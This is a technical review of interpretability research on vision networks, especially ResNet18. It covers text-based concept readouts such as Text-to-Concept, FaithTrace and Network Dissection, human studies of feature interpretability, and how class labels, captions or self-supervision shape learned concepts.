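A linear probe needs new labels for every property. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, avoided this by using CLIP, which gives matching images and texts similar vectors. For each ImageNet training photograph, they computed the network's features h and CLIP's image vector e. They then fitted a matrix W and a constant vector b to minimise the average of

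‖Wh + b − e‖².

This map needs no labels, and fitting it once makes it possible to test any phrase. CLIP converts the phrase into a text vector t, and the cosine between t and Wh + b measures how well the phrase fits the photograph. Since

t·(Wh + b) = (Wᵀt)·h + t·b,

each phrase corresponds to a direction Wᵀt in the network's own feature space, apart from the scaling in the cosine.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 28 attributes on RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the phrases predicted the attributes with an AUC of 0.80, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. Object parts were predicted best and colours worst. A linear classifier given only the 28 phrase scores recognised the ten classes with 93.8% accuracy, close to the 94.5% reached with the true attribute labels.

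In other tests, networks trained on ImageNet recognised textures and simple shapes far better than chance, but most barely beat chance at recognising digits. Most also classified colours more accurately than CLIP, though the colour test had only eleven plain patches, so a single patch changed the accuracy by nine percentage points. Missing information is a less likely explanation for the poor colour results on RIVAL10, because linear probes read colours well from another ImageNet ResNet-50. The map to CLIP may not preserve colour accurately.

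Moayeri and colleagues aligned ResNet18 and other networks with CLIP, but their accuracy tests mainly used networks with about 25 million parameters, more than twice as many as ResNet18 has.

### Does the concept come from the encoder or from CLIP?

The map receives only the network's features for each photograph, so two photographs with identical features get identical scores for every phrase. CLIP can't add information about a particular photograph, but it can add associations between a class and other things. If the features contained only the class, the best map would send every photograph of a duck to the average CLIP vector of the training photographs of ducks. Most of these show water, so the average would probably lie close to the phrase "water". A photograph of a duck on a lawn would then score highly for "water" too.

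The RIVAL10 results don't rule out this explanation, because the attributes are closely linked to the ten classes. A readout that recognised only the class could have a fairly high AUC for "wings" or "wheels". Comparing photographs within one class would be more informative.

Another experiment suggests that the features do contain more than the class. Moayeri and colleagues compared their original map, fitted to match CLIP's image vectors, with one fitted to predict the ImageNet labels using CLIP's vectors for the class names. For two ResNet-50s, one of them trained without labels, the original map was 1.5 points less accurate on tasks similar to ImageNet but 14.7 points more accurate on unrelated ones, such as textures, colours and hair. Both maps receive the same features, so these features must contain information about the unrelated tasks that the label-based map loses.

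Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *Unlocking Text Capabilities in Vision Models*, argue that Text-to-Concept mainly interprets CLIP, since the map is trained to imitate CLIP's image encoder. This seems too strong as a claim about where the information comes from, but it is a fair warning against assuming that the classifier uses everything the map finds. The map can use any information in the features that helps predict CLIP's vector, including information that the classifier ignores. Moayeri and colleagues suggest fitting the map to the network's predictions instead when faithfulness to the network matters more.

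### Phrases that affect the ResNet18's prediction

Two later methods try to select phrases that describe what the classifier uses rather than what the photograph shows. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) introduced one of them, TEXTER. It finds the six units or dictionary entries that contribute most to the predicted class, generates an image that activates them strongly, and uses the map to CLIP to find phrases that fit this image instead of the photograph. For one photograph that a network classified as "person", Text-to-Concept returned "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", while TEXTER returned "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

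*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) presents FaithTrace, a method that directly measures a phrase's effect on class scores. It finds the unit vector u along which a small change to the features most increases their similarity to the phrase. Moving the features one unit along u changes the score of class c by w_c·u. FaithTrace keeps the phrases whose directions most raise the predicted class's score.

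Yamauchi and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The candidates for each prediction were 130 phrases that language models had written for the class or the photograph. In the ResNet18 results below, the first two columns of numbers are for each method's top phrase. The last column is for the top three phrases and adds up the changes in the class's confidence over six steps of increasing size. This confidence depends on the class's lead over the closest competing class.

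| Method | Mean change in class score | Phrases that lower the score | Summed change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | −0.088 | 83.0% | −0.007 |
| Text-to-Concept | 0.024 | 43.8% | −0.009 |
| TEXTER | 0.062 | 30.9% | 0.016 |
| FaithTrace | 0.161 | 3.7% | 0.087 |

Text-to-Concept's best phrase for a photograph lowered the score of the predicted class in 43.8% of cases. Its phrases did no better than random ones on the measure that includes the closest rival. A phrase can therefore fit the features well and still be a poor guide to what the ImageNet ResNet18 uses.

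FaithTrace's advantage is partly automatic because it ranks phrases by the same score that the first two columns report. Surprisingly, 83% of the random phrases lowered the score, even though language models wrote them to describe the predicted class or the photograph. This may be because CLIP's text vectors share something that its image vectors lack, so a step towards any phrase also moves the features away from those of ordinary photographs. If so, a negative effect doesn't always mean that the network uses the named thing as evidence against the class.

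TEXTER's own evaluation has a similar weakness. It compared the phrases with images that TEXTER had generated, which favours TEXTER. Yamauchi and colleagues used a ResNet18 whose last layer they had refitted to PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs that often show several objects. The average match between phrases and images was 0.2065 for random phrases, 0.2086 for Text-to-Concept and 0.2155 for TEXTER. These differences may be too small to matter.

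The phrases can suggest that a background influences a prediction. In one of the FaithTrace experiments, a network mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Text-to-Concept described the photograph as "bird in motion", which slightly lowered the heron score, while FaithTrace chose "wetland habitat", which raised it. Most training photographs of this heron show wetlands, so the background may have caused the mistake. But the direction for "wetland habitat" may also reflect what herons look like, because CLIP has probably learned from many pictures of wading birds in wetlands. Replacing the background behind the jay would distinguish between the two explanations.

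### Reading features as text without CLIP

Sammani and colleagues removed CLIP from the procedure. They trained a small three-layer network to map a classifier's features into the space of MiniLM, a text encoder that has never processed images. They trained the network to make the similarities between each mapped photograph and the 1,000 class names match the classifier's own probabilities for that photograph. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the new version was 75.80% accurate, compared with 76.13% for the original classifier.

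The mapped features can then be compared with any word. This ties the readout closely to the classifier's predictions, but makes it harder to tell whether the other words come from the photograph. If the mapped features of a goldfish photograph lie close to the text "goldfish", they will also lie close to "fins" and "orange", even when the fins are hidden, because the text encoder associates these words.

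Sammani and colleagues report some errors that illustrate this effect. Photographs of the class "drake", a male duck, matched "Rihanna" and "lyric" because the text encoder associates the name with the musician Drake. Photographs of the parrot "African grey" matched "Ethiopian" and "Tanzania". These associations contributed only about 0.01% of the class score and were less of a problem with a word list designed for ImageNet, but they show that a readout can return concepts that did not come from the image encoder.

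Sammani and colleagues also rebuilt the classifier so that it predicts classes from concept scores. When they zeroed the scores of five concepts closely related to the correct class, the ResNet-50 version's accuracy on ten ImageNet classes fell from 96.8% to 76.0%. This is limited evidence about the original network. The weights between concepts and classes come from the similarity of their text vectors, so removing the concepts closest to a class name is bound to lower that class's score.

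### Transfer to other tasks

Transfer experiments give indirect evidence about what information features retain. Researchers freeze a trained network and fit a new classifier to its features for another task. High accuracy means the features contain information about the new classes, but it doesn't identify the concepts that carry that information.

Simon Kornblith and colleagues reported in 2021 that training losses which separate the ImageNet classes more clearly tend to produce features that transfer less well to other tasks. This may be because pulling the photographs of a class together removes differences between them that another task needs. A network can thus become better at classifying its own classes while its features become less informative about other things.

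The results of Hadi Salman and colleagues (2020) also count against using ImageNet accuracy to measure how much information features retain. They studied networks, including ResNet18s, that were adversarially trained, meaning trained on photographs with small alterations designed to cause mistakes. These networks were less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary ones, but their features often transferred better. Better transfer doesn't necessarily mean the features contain more information, because the same information may just be easier for a new classifier to use.

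Sammani and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer, without fitting anything to the new task. They compared mapped features with the names of the scene classes in Places365. The ImageNet ResNet-50 classified 10.58% of photographs correctly, while a version with shuffled classifier weights classified 0.24% correctly, close to chance. The network's features therefore contain some information about scenes, even though its training labels mostly name objects.

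Sammani and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the classifier itself, noting that even a linear probe on CLIP's ResNet-50 reaches only 53.40% on Places365. But that probe was trained on labelled scenes, while the text readout used only the scene names. A linear probe on the ImageNet ResNet-50's own features would show how much of the gap comes from information missing from those features and how much from translating them into text.

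## The same kind of network trained on other labels or without labels

An ideal test of how ImageNet's labels shape a ResNet18's features would compare two ResNet18s trained on the same photographs for the same length of time, one with those labels and one with other labels or none. Both networks would be described with the same list of concepts. If the architecture, photographs, training length or list also differs, a difference between the networks may have nothing to do with the labels. None of the studies below keeps all four the same with a ResNet18.

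Training details can matter a great deal even when the labels stay the same. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared several versions of AlexNet trained on scene photographs. It used Network Dissection to count the concepts with at least one detector in the last convolutional layer, meaning a unit whose strong responses overlap sufficiently with the regions outlined for that concept. Starting from different random weights hardly changed the count. Adding batch normalisation lowered it considerably, although accuracy rose slightly. Leaving out dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Widening the layer from 256 to 768 units raised the count greatly, with almost no change in accuracy. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear only after about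 10,000 training steps of 256 photographs each, or roughly one pass through the data.

### ImageNet labels and scene labels

Bau and colleagues found detectors for more concepts in networks trained on the scene labels of Places than in networks trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues extended the comparison to five architectures, including ResNet-152, and found the same overall result. They attribute this to scenes consisting of many objects. Detecting a bed helps to recognise a bedroom, so training a network to classify rooms encourages a bed detector to form.

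The comparison keeps the architecture and the concept list fixed, but both the photographs and the labels differ. Places365 has 1.6 million photographs of rooms, streets and landscapes. Most of these photographs show many things at once, while ImageNet photographs tend to centre on one object. A network might develop more object detectors from the Places365 photographs regardless of their labels.

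In AlexNets trained on either ImageNet or Places, a random rotation of the last convolutional layer lowered the number of concepts with a detector, so concepts line up with single units under both sets of labels. The number fell more in the Places network, but it was also higher there before the rotation.

Zhou and colleagues also took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places, then did the reverse, which shows how individual units change with the task. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept after the move from ImageNet to Places, and 135 did after the move from Places to ImageNet. Three units that had detected dogs in the ImageNet network came to detect waterfalls, horses and cows. Places has scene classes such as "pasture" and "corral", where horses and cows are common. Several units in the network that moved to ImageNet became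 dog detectors, as expected from ImageNet's many dog breeds.

The new concepts often resembled the old ones. Of the 117 units whose concepts changed when networks trained on ImageNet were retrained on Places, 47 kept responding to a similar shape, 31 to a similar texture, 18 to similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object. Only 8 had no clear link with their earlier concept. The retrained networks were almost as accurate as networks trained on the new data set from the start, even though more than half of their units had kept their old concepts. The concepts that units represent can therefore depend on a network's earlier training as well as on its current labels.

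One of the networks in this work, a ResNet18, learned from scratch to produce features from which a language model could write captions for photographs in COCO, a data set with five captions per image. Many object detectors emerged in its last stage. This could be because captions usually mention several objects, or because of the photographs themselves. Training a ResNet18 on the same photographs with one class label each would help to separate the two explanations.

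### Encoding and decoding directions

Counting units misses concepts that lie along directions in feature space rather than in single units. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) searches for two such directions per concept in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365. The encoding direction is how the features change when the picture contains more of the concept. The decoding direction gives the weights used to read the concept from the features. The two can differ because other things also change the features.

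For a single concept, the features x at one position of the grid are

x = αs + βd,

where s is the encoding direction, α the amount of the concept, d a disturbance and β its strength. A decoding direction w recovers α if w·s = 1 and w·d = 0. Suppose "dog" has the encoding direction (1, 0) and bright light moves the features along (1, 1). A picture with α = 2 and β = 3 then has the features (5, 3). Reading along the encoding direction gives 5, which mixes the dog with the light. The decoding direction (1, −1) gives 5 − 3 = 2, the right amount of dog.

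If the light varies independently of the dogs, s can also be estimated from w. With z = w·x, the encoding direction is the covariance of x and z divided by the variance of z.

The method learns the directions from the pictures in Broden, Network Dissection's annotated collection, without using their labels. It favours detectors that leave only a few concepts active at each position in the grid, and penalises detectors that are active too often. It also uses the rest of the network, favouring directions for which the network's prediction becomes uncertain where the concept detectors are uncertain. Network Dissection then labels the detectors.

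Doumanoglou and colleagues checked whether the two directions of a pair belong together by changing a picture's pixels to increase a detector's response. If they do, the features should move along the encoding direction. In a version with 448 directions, the cosine between the actual movement and the encoding direction was above 0.7 in about 90% of cases. For 296 of the 448 directions, moving the features along the encoding direction had a significant effect on at least one scene class, compared with random directions.

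With 512 directions, the method found detectors for 269 different concepts, compared with 204 for the network's 512 units. On 86% of image patches, at least one direction was active, compared with 49% for the units. Some concepts in this network are therefore easier to find along directions than in single units.

### How far the concept list favours scenes

Doumanoglou and colleagues did not apply their method to an ImageNet ResNet18. The closest match among their networks is VGG16, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet, whose last convolutional layer also has 512 channels. The table gives the number of different concepts that have a detector.

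| Type of concept | Places365 ResNet18, units | Places365 ResNet18, directions | ImageNet VGG16, units | ImageNet VGG16, directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 135 | 165 | 17 | 9 |
| Objects | 43 | 66 | 34 | 40 |
| Parts | 8 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Materials | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Textures | 17 | 22 | 23 | 19 |
| Colours | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 204 | 269 | 90 | 85 |
| All except scenes | 69 | 104 | 73 | 76 |

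When directions are compared, the Places365 network has detectors for 3.2 times as many concepts as the ImageNet network, but most of the difference comes from scenes. Without scenes, the ratio falls to 1.4. When single units are compared, the ImageNet network has detectors for 73 concepts and the Places365 network for 69.

Many of Broden's 468 scene labels probably coincide with classes that the Places365 network was trained to recognize, so the count partly measures how well the network classifies scenes. The ImageNet network has no similar advantage because Broden has no separate labels for dog breeds, and this could affect its count considerably. Of the 367 detector directions in VGG16, 260 are labeled as object parts, but they share only 14 part labels. Some of them may respond to the heads of different animals, which Broden would count as one concept.

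The architecture also affects these numbers. Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, has 2,048 channels in the layer that Doumanoglou and colleagues studied. With 2,048 directions, it had detectors for 243 concepts, including 113 scenes. A network trained on ImageNet labels can therefore represent scenes, and the low figure of 9 for VGG16 may be a poor guide to what an ImageNet ResNet18 would score.

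The gap is smaller on a measure that needs no labels. For each direction, Doumanoglou and colleagues cropped the parts of 100 pictures where the concept seemed most certain and averaged the distances between the crops' CLIP vectors. A lower average means more similar crops. The Places365 ResNet18 scored 6.73 and VGG16 scored 7.09. The ResNet18's units scored 7.02, so most of its advantage disappears when its units, rather than its directions, are compared with VGG16's directions. The crops still came from Broden, whose many scene photographs resemble the Places network's training data more than VGG16's.

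### Early networks trained without labels

Self-supervised training replaces human labels with a task made from the data. Zhou and colleagues tested networks trained on twelve such tasks, including rearranging the pieces of a scrambled picture, colouring a greyscale one and predicting the sounds that go with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained on Places365 labels had detectors for more concepts than any of them.

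The concepts each network detected depended on the task it was trained on. The network that restored colours had almost no colour detectors, because it received only greyscale pictures. The network that predicted sounds had some object detectors, perhaps because people and cars make recognisable noises. The network that solved picture puzzles had some head detectors.

All but one of the networks used AlexNet or a similar architecture, and the concept list was the same for all. The training data differed because several of the tasks required video. The results are now mainly of historical interest because later methods such as SimCLR and DINO instead compare altered copies of the same photograph.

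### Are features learned from labels easier to understand?

Two claims about networks trained on labels are easy to confuse: that people find their features easier to understand, and that those features cover fewer concepts. Both could be true, since a network with fifty features that anyone could name would be easy to understand even if it represented little else.

*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) tested whether people can learn the groups that self-supervised networks sort photographs into. Participants saw several photographs from a group, then chose which of two new photographs belonged to it. The groups came from MoCo and from SeLa, a method that assigns photographs to clusters during training. A group's purity measures how closely it matches a single ImageNet class.

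| Groups | Correct, wrong photograph chosen at random | Correct, wrong photograph from a similar group |
|---|---|---|
| SeLa, purity 0.3 to 0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% |
| SeLa, purity 0.4 to 0.5 | 94.2% | 60.0% |
| SeLa, purity 0.9 to 1 | 98.8% | 72.2% |
| MoCo, purity 0.3 to 0.4 | 89.8% | 56.8% |
| MoCo, purity 0.4 to 0.5 | 93.8% | 63.2% |
| MoCo, purity 0.9 to 1 | 99.2% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet classes | 99.0% | not tested |

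People can thus learn many groups that match no ImageNet class well. But their accuracy dropped sharply when the wrong photograph came from a similar group, and for the least pure groups it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. People may need only a rough idea of a group to score well when the wrong photograph is chosen at random. The comparison is also with the ImageNet labels themselves, not with groups from a network trained on them.

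Other studies test single units with a similar choice between two pictures. In the usual version, which Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced in 2021, participants see pictures that activate a unit strongly and pictures that activate it weakly, then decide which of two new pictures activates it strongly. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test in 2023 to 80 units from each of nine networks and concluded that more capable networks are not necessarily easier to understand.

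Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people can do well on this test without understanding the unit. For example, a participant who can see only the weakly activating pictures, all of corn, can rule out a new picture of corn. To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal little about what it detects. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% of 1,840 trials for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

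In the original test, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the order reverses, since the transformer is then further above its baseline. That conclusion depends on how one corrects for guessing. Dividing each network's gain by the points available above its baseline gives 57% for both (23 of 40 for the ResNet-50 and 26.4 of 46.4 for the transformer). With either correction, the original three-point difference is not evidence that the ResNet-50 is easier to understand.

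### Pointing at features and describing them

For their main study, Colin and colleagues designed two tests that did not involve choosing between pictures and applied them to six vision transformers. Two of the models were trained with class labels, two on images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3), and two on images with text (CLIP and SigLIP). The last four are foundation models, which are trained on large datasets for use in many tasks.

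They tested the entries of sparse autoencoders rather than single units, training one autoencoder on each network's last features for the ImageNet photographs. Each autoencoder had ten times as many entries as the network had features, with 38 active at a time. To select entries that matter for predictions, they fitted a linear classifier for ImageNet to every network, took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories, and chose the three entries that contributed most to each prediction.

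Participants saw a synthetic picture made to activate the entry, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heat maps showing where it was active. In one test, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the entry to be active. In the other, they described the entry in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

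The score for a click, called localizability, starts from the heat map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and m the same share for the map's average value. The score is

0.5·p/m if p < m, and 0.5 + 0.5·(p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

If 70% of the pixels have values below the average, a click on a pixel whose value exceeds that of 91% of all pixels scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.3 = 0.85. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues describe as chance. But clicks at random places would score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, where m is the fraction of pixels below the average value. In this example that is 0.4. The average score for random clicks therefore still varies somewhat between entries.

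A description's plausibility is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the description and for crops of the nine photographs. The chance level is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same entry. The table gives the median scores. Its second column of localizability scores uses the same clicks but heat maps from a different method.

| Network | Training | Localizability | With other heat maps | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
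|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and texts | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and texts | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

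ViT-B, which is the same size as the four foundation models, scored higher than all of them on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Its lead on plausibility remains when CLIP is replaced as the measuring model by any of six others that compare images with texts. The localizability gap is less certain. With the other heat maps, ViT-B leads DINOv3 by only 1.4 points, and ViT-S, the smaller network trained on labels, falls behind both DINOv3 and CLIP.

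Participants were most confident about DINOv2's entries, although these had the lowest localizability and agreement. People who feel sure of a feature's meaning after looking at its top pictures may therefore be wrong, so untested descriptions warrant caution.

The networks whose entries respond in small, confined regions were the easiest to understand. Locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with plausibility. This seems reasonable, because people can more easily name what an entry responds to when the response is confined to one ear than when it is spread over half the picture. Accuracy on ImageNet had no significant correlation with any of the three measures. But with only six networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant, and the ones for accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60. More accurate networks could therefore still be harder to understand.

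The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of the effect of labels. First, the foundation models learned from different and usually much larger collections of images, so the gap may come from the data instead of the missing labels. Second, the tests used ImageNet photographs and entries chosen for their importance to ImageNet classes. This favours networks trained to recognise those classes, because their most important features are likely to match things with familiar names.

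The lesson about guessing is the one that applies most directly to ResNet18, because a ResNet-50 had the larger bias. The scores don't carry over. The transformers with 16-pixel patches have 196 positions per photograph, while stage 4 of ResNet18 has 49, each of which can depend on most of the picture. People might find the stage 4 features harder to locate for that reason alone. The penultimate features have no positions, so only the description test would apply to them. The link between locality and clear meaning might also hold in ResNet18, but that needs testing on convolutional networks.

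### Do features learned from labels cover fewer concepts?

Kalibhat and colleagues' results for FALCON suggest narrower coverage in the network trained on labels. FALCON described a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels with far fewer different words than five ResNet-50s trained on the same photographs without labels. But it also found far fewer interpretable groups of units in the label-trained network, and the number of words per group, about two, was similar across the networks. The shortage of words may therefore come mainly from FALCON's threshold for including a group.

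Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, measured coverage without such a threshold. They sorted the ImageNet photographs into K clusters according to a network's features and fitted a linear model that predicts a photograph's cluster from the concepts it shows. This is a linear probe in reverse. The score is the mutual information

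I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | concepts),

where H(cluster) is the uncertainty about a photograph's cluster, and H(cluster | concepts) is the uncertainty that remains once its concepts are known.

Suppose a network sorts images into four equally large clusters, one each for red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. The uncertainty about which cluster an image belongs to is 2 bits. Colour and shape together remove all of it, so the score is 2 bits, while shape alone would remove 1 bit. A linear probe for "red" could still fail on these features. If the clusters lay at the corners of a square, with the two red ones diagonally opposite each other, no straight line would separate red from blue.

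The concept list was much broader than Broden, with objects, scenes, materials, textures, colours, writing, mood and photographic style. Since nobody had labelled ImageNet for all of these, other trained networks supplied the labels. Laina and colleagues found that all the encoders they tested, whether trained with or without labels, captured concepts well beyond the ImageNet classes. Some clusters matched objects, and others matched scenery, materials, textures or combinations of concepts. Methods that did better on standard tests recovered more of the ImageNet classes and relied less on simple concepts such as textures. The preference for textures in early self-supervised networks therefore probably came from their training tasks, not from the lack of labels itself.

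Networks trained with and without labels should differ most in their last layers. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) compared training on labels with contrastive training, the family that includes SimCLR, using the same architecture and simple images. The middle layers became similar, but the last few diverged rapidly as each network fitted its own objective. The contrastive network's middle layers also came to fit the class labels, but those of the network trained on labels did not come to fit the contrastive objective.

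This asymmetry fits the idea that labels lead to narrower features. A contrastive network has to distinguish individual photographs, which usually requires most of the features that distinguish classes, and others. If the same holds for ResNet18, stages 1 to 3 would depend less on the ImageNet labels than stage 4 does, and the penultimate layer would be the most likely to lack concepts.

A method for finding such missing concepts already exists. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compare two networks one concept at a time. For a chosen class, they cut photographs into patches and write the activations of the first network as

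A_1 ≈ U_1 W_1.

The rows of W_1 are concepts, and U_1 contains the amount of each concept in each patch. A linear regression then predicts U_1 from the activations of the second network. If the predicted amounts of a concept correlate strongly with the real values, the second network contains the concept too. In an illustration with blue jays, both networks represent the sky behind the bird, but one represents the bird's tail poorly.

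The correlation covers all the patches, not just those with the strongest responses, because two networks can have the same top patches for a concept but respond differently to the rest. A further test replaces one concept's values with the predicted ones to see whether the difference changes the first network's output.

Kondapaneni and colleagues compared four pairs of networks, including a ResNet18 and a ResNet-50 both trained on ImageNet. None of the pairs compares a network trained with labels to one trained without them. Even DINO and MAE, which first learned from images alone, were then trained on bird species labels. Applying the method to an ImageNet ResNet18 and a ResNet18 trained with SimCLR on the same photographs would address coverage far more directly than comparing counts of words or detectors.

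Colin and colleagues' selection of entries is weak evidence for the opposite. For each network they chose an entry 1,677 times, often the same one for several photographs. Their choices included 1,305 different entries for the ViT-B trained on labels, only 545 for CLIP, and numbers in between for the other four networks. So a network trained on labels can use a wide variety of features. But more entries need not mean more concepts, because the ViT-B trained on labels may have a separate entry for each of several similar classes where CLIP has one for all of them.

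### Captions instead of class labels

CLIP learns from captions, which can mention much more than a single class. It also usually trains on far more data. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that the standard CLIP learned from 400 million images and DINO from 1.28 million. To separate the effect of the captions from that of the data, they trained both models from scratch on the same 10 million images, using the same transformer architecture, for 20 epochs each. This comparison has the most strictly controlled training of those covered here. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes on the resulting features.

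| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR10 classes | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |

The two networks did about equally well on general classes, but CLIP was much better at car models and clearly better at bird species. Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help with fine distinctions. Flowers are an exception, perhaps because colour and petal shape are enough to tell many of them apart, or because car model names appear in captions more often than flower names.

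They also looked for pairs of images whose features were similar in one network (a cosine above 0.8) but not in the other (below 0.5). The pairs that were similar in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or contain writing, even when their styles differed, while those that were similar in DINO tended to have similar colours and styles. When they connected each network to a language model, the CLIP version correctly answered 47.5% of questions about text in pictures, compared with 40.0% for the DINO version. Training with captions therefore changes which concepts stand out in the features, even though accuracy on ImageNet is almost the same.

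Like captions, ImageNet's labels name objects and rarely mention colours or styles, so a ResNet18 trained on them might also group photographs more by object and less by colour than one trained without labels. However, the experiment did not include a network trained on class labels, and ImageNet networks rely on texture, which is a reason not to expect them to behave just like CLIP.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, report more abstract concepts in CLIP. One dictionary entry responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responded to crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. They found no reliable equivalents in DINOv2, where the entry closest to "Brazil" responded most strongly to lamps.

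They attribute the difference to language, since the pictures of Brazil have little in common visually. But the evidence comes from inspecting entries by hand, and CLIP and DINOv2 learned from different images. A dictionary also contains only some of the directions in a network, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the concept is absent. A fairer test would be to search for a "Brazil" entry in the CLIP and DINO networks that Liu and colleagues trained on the same images.
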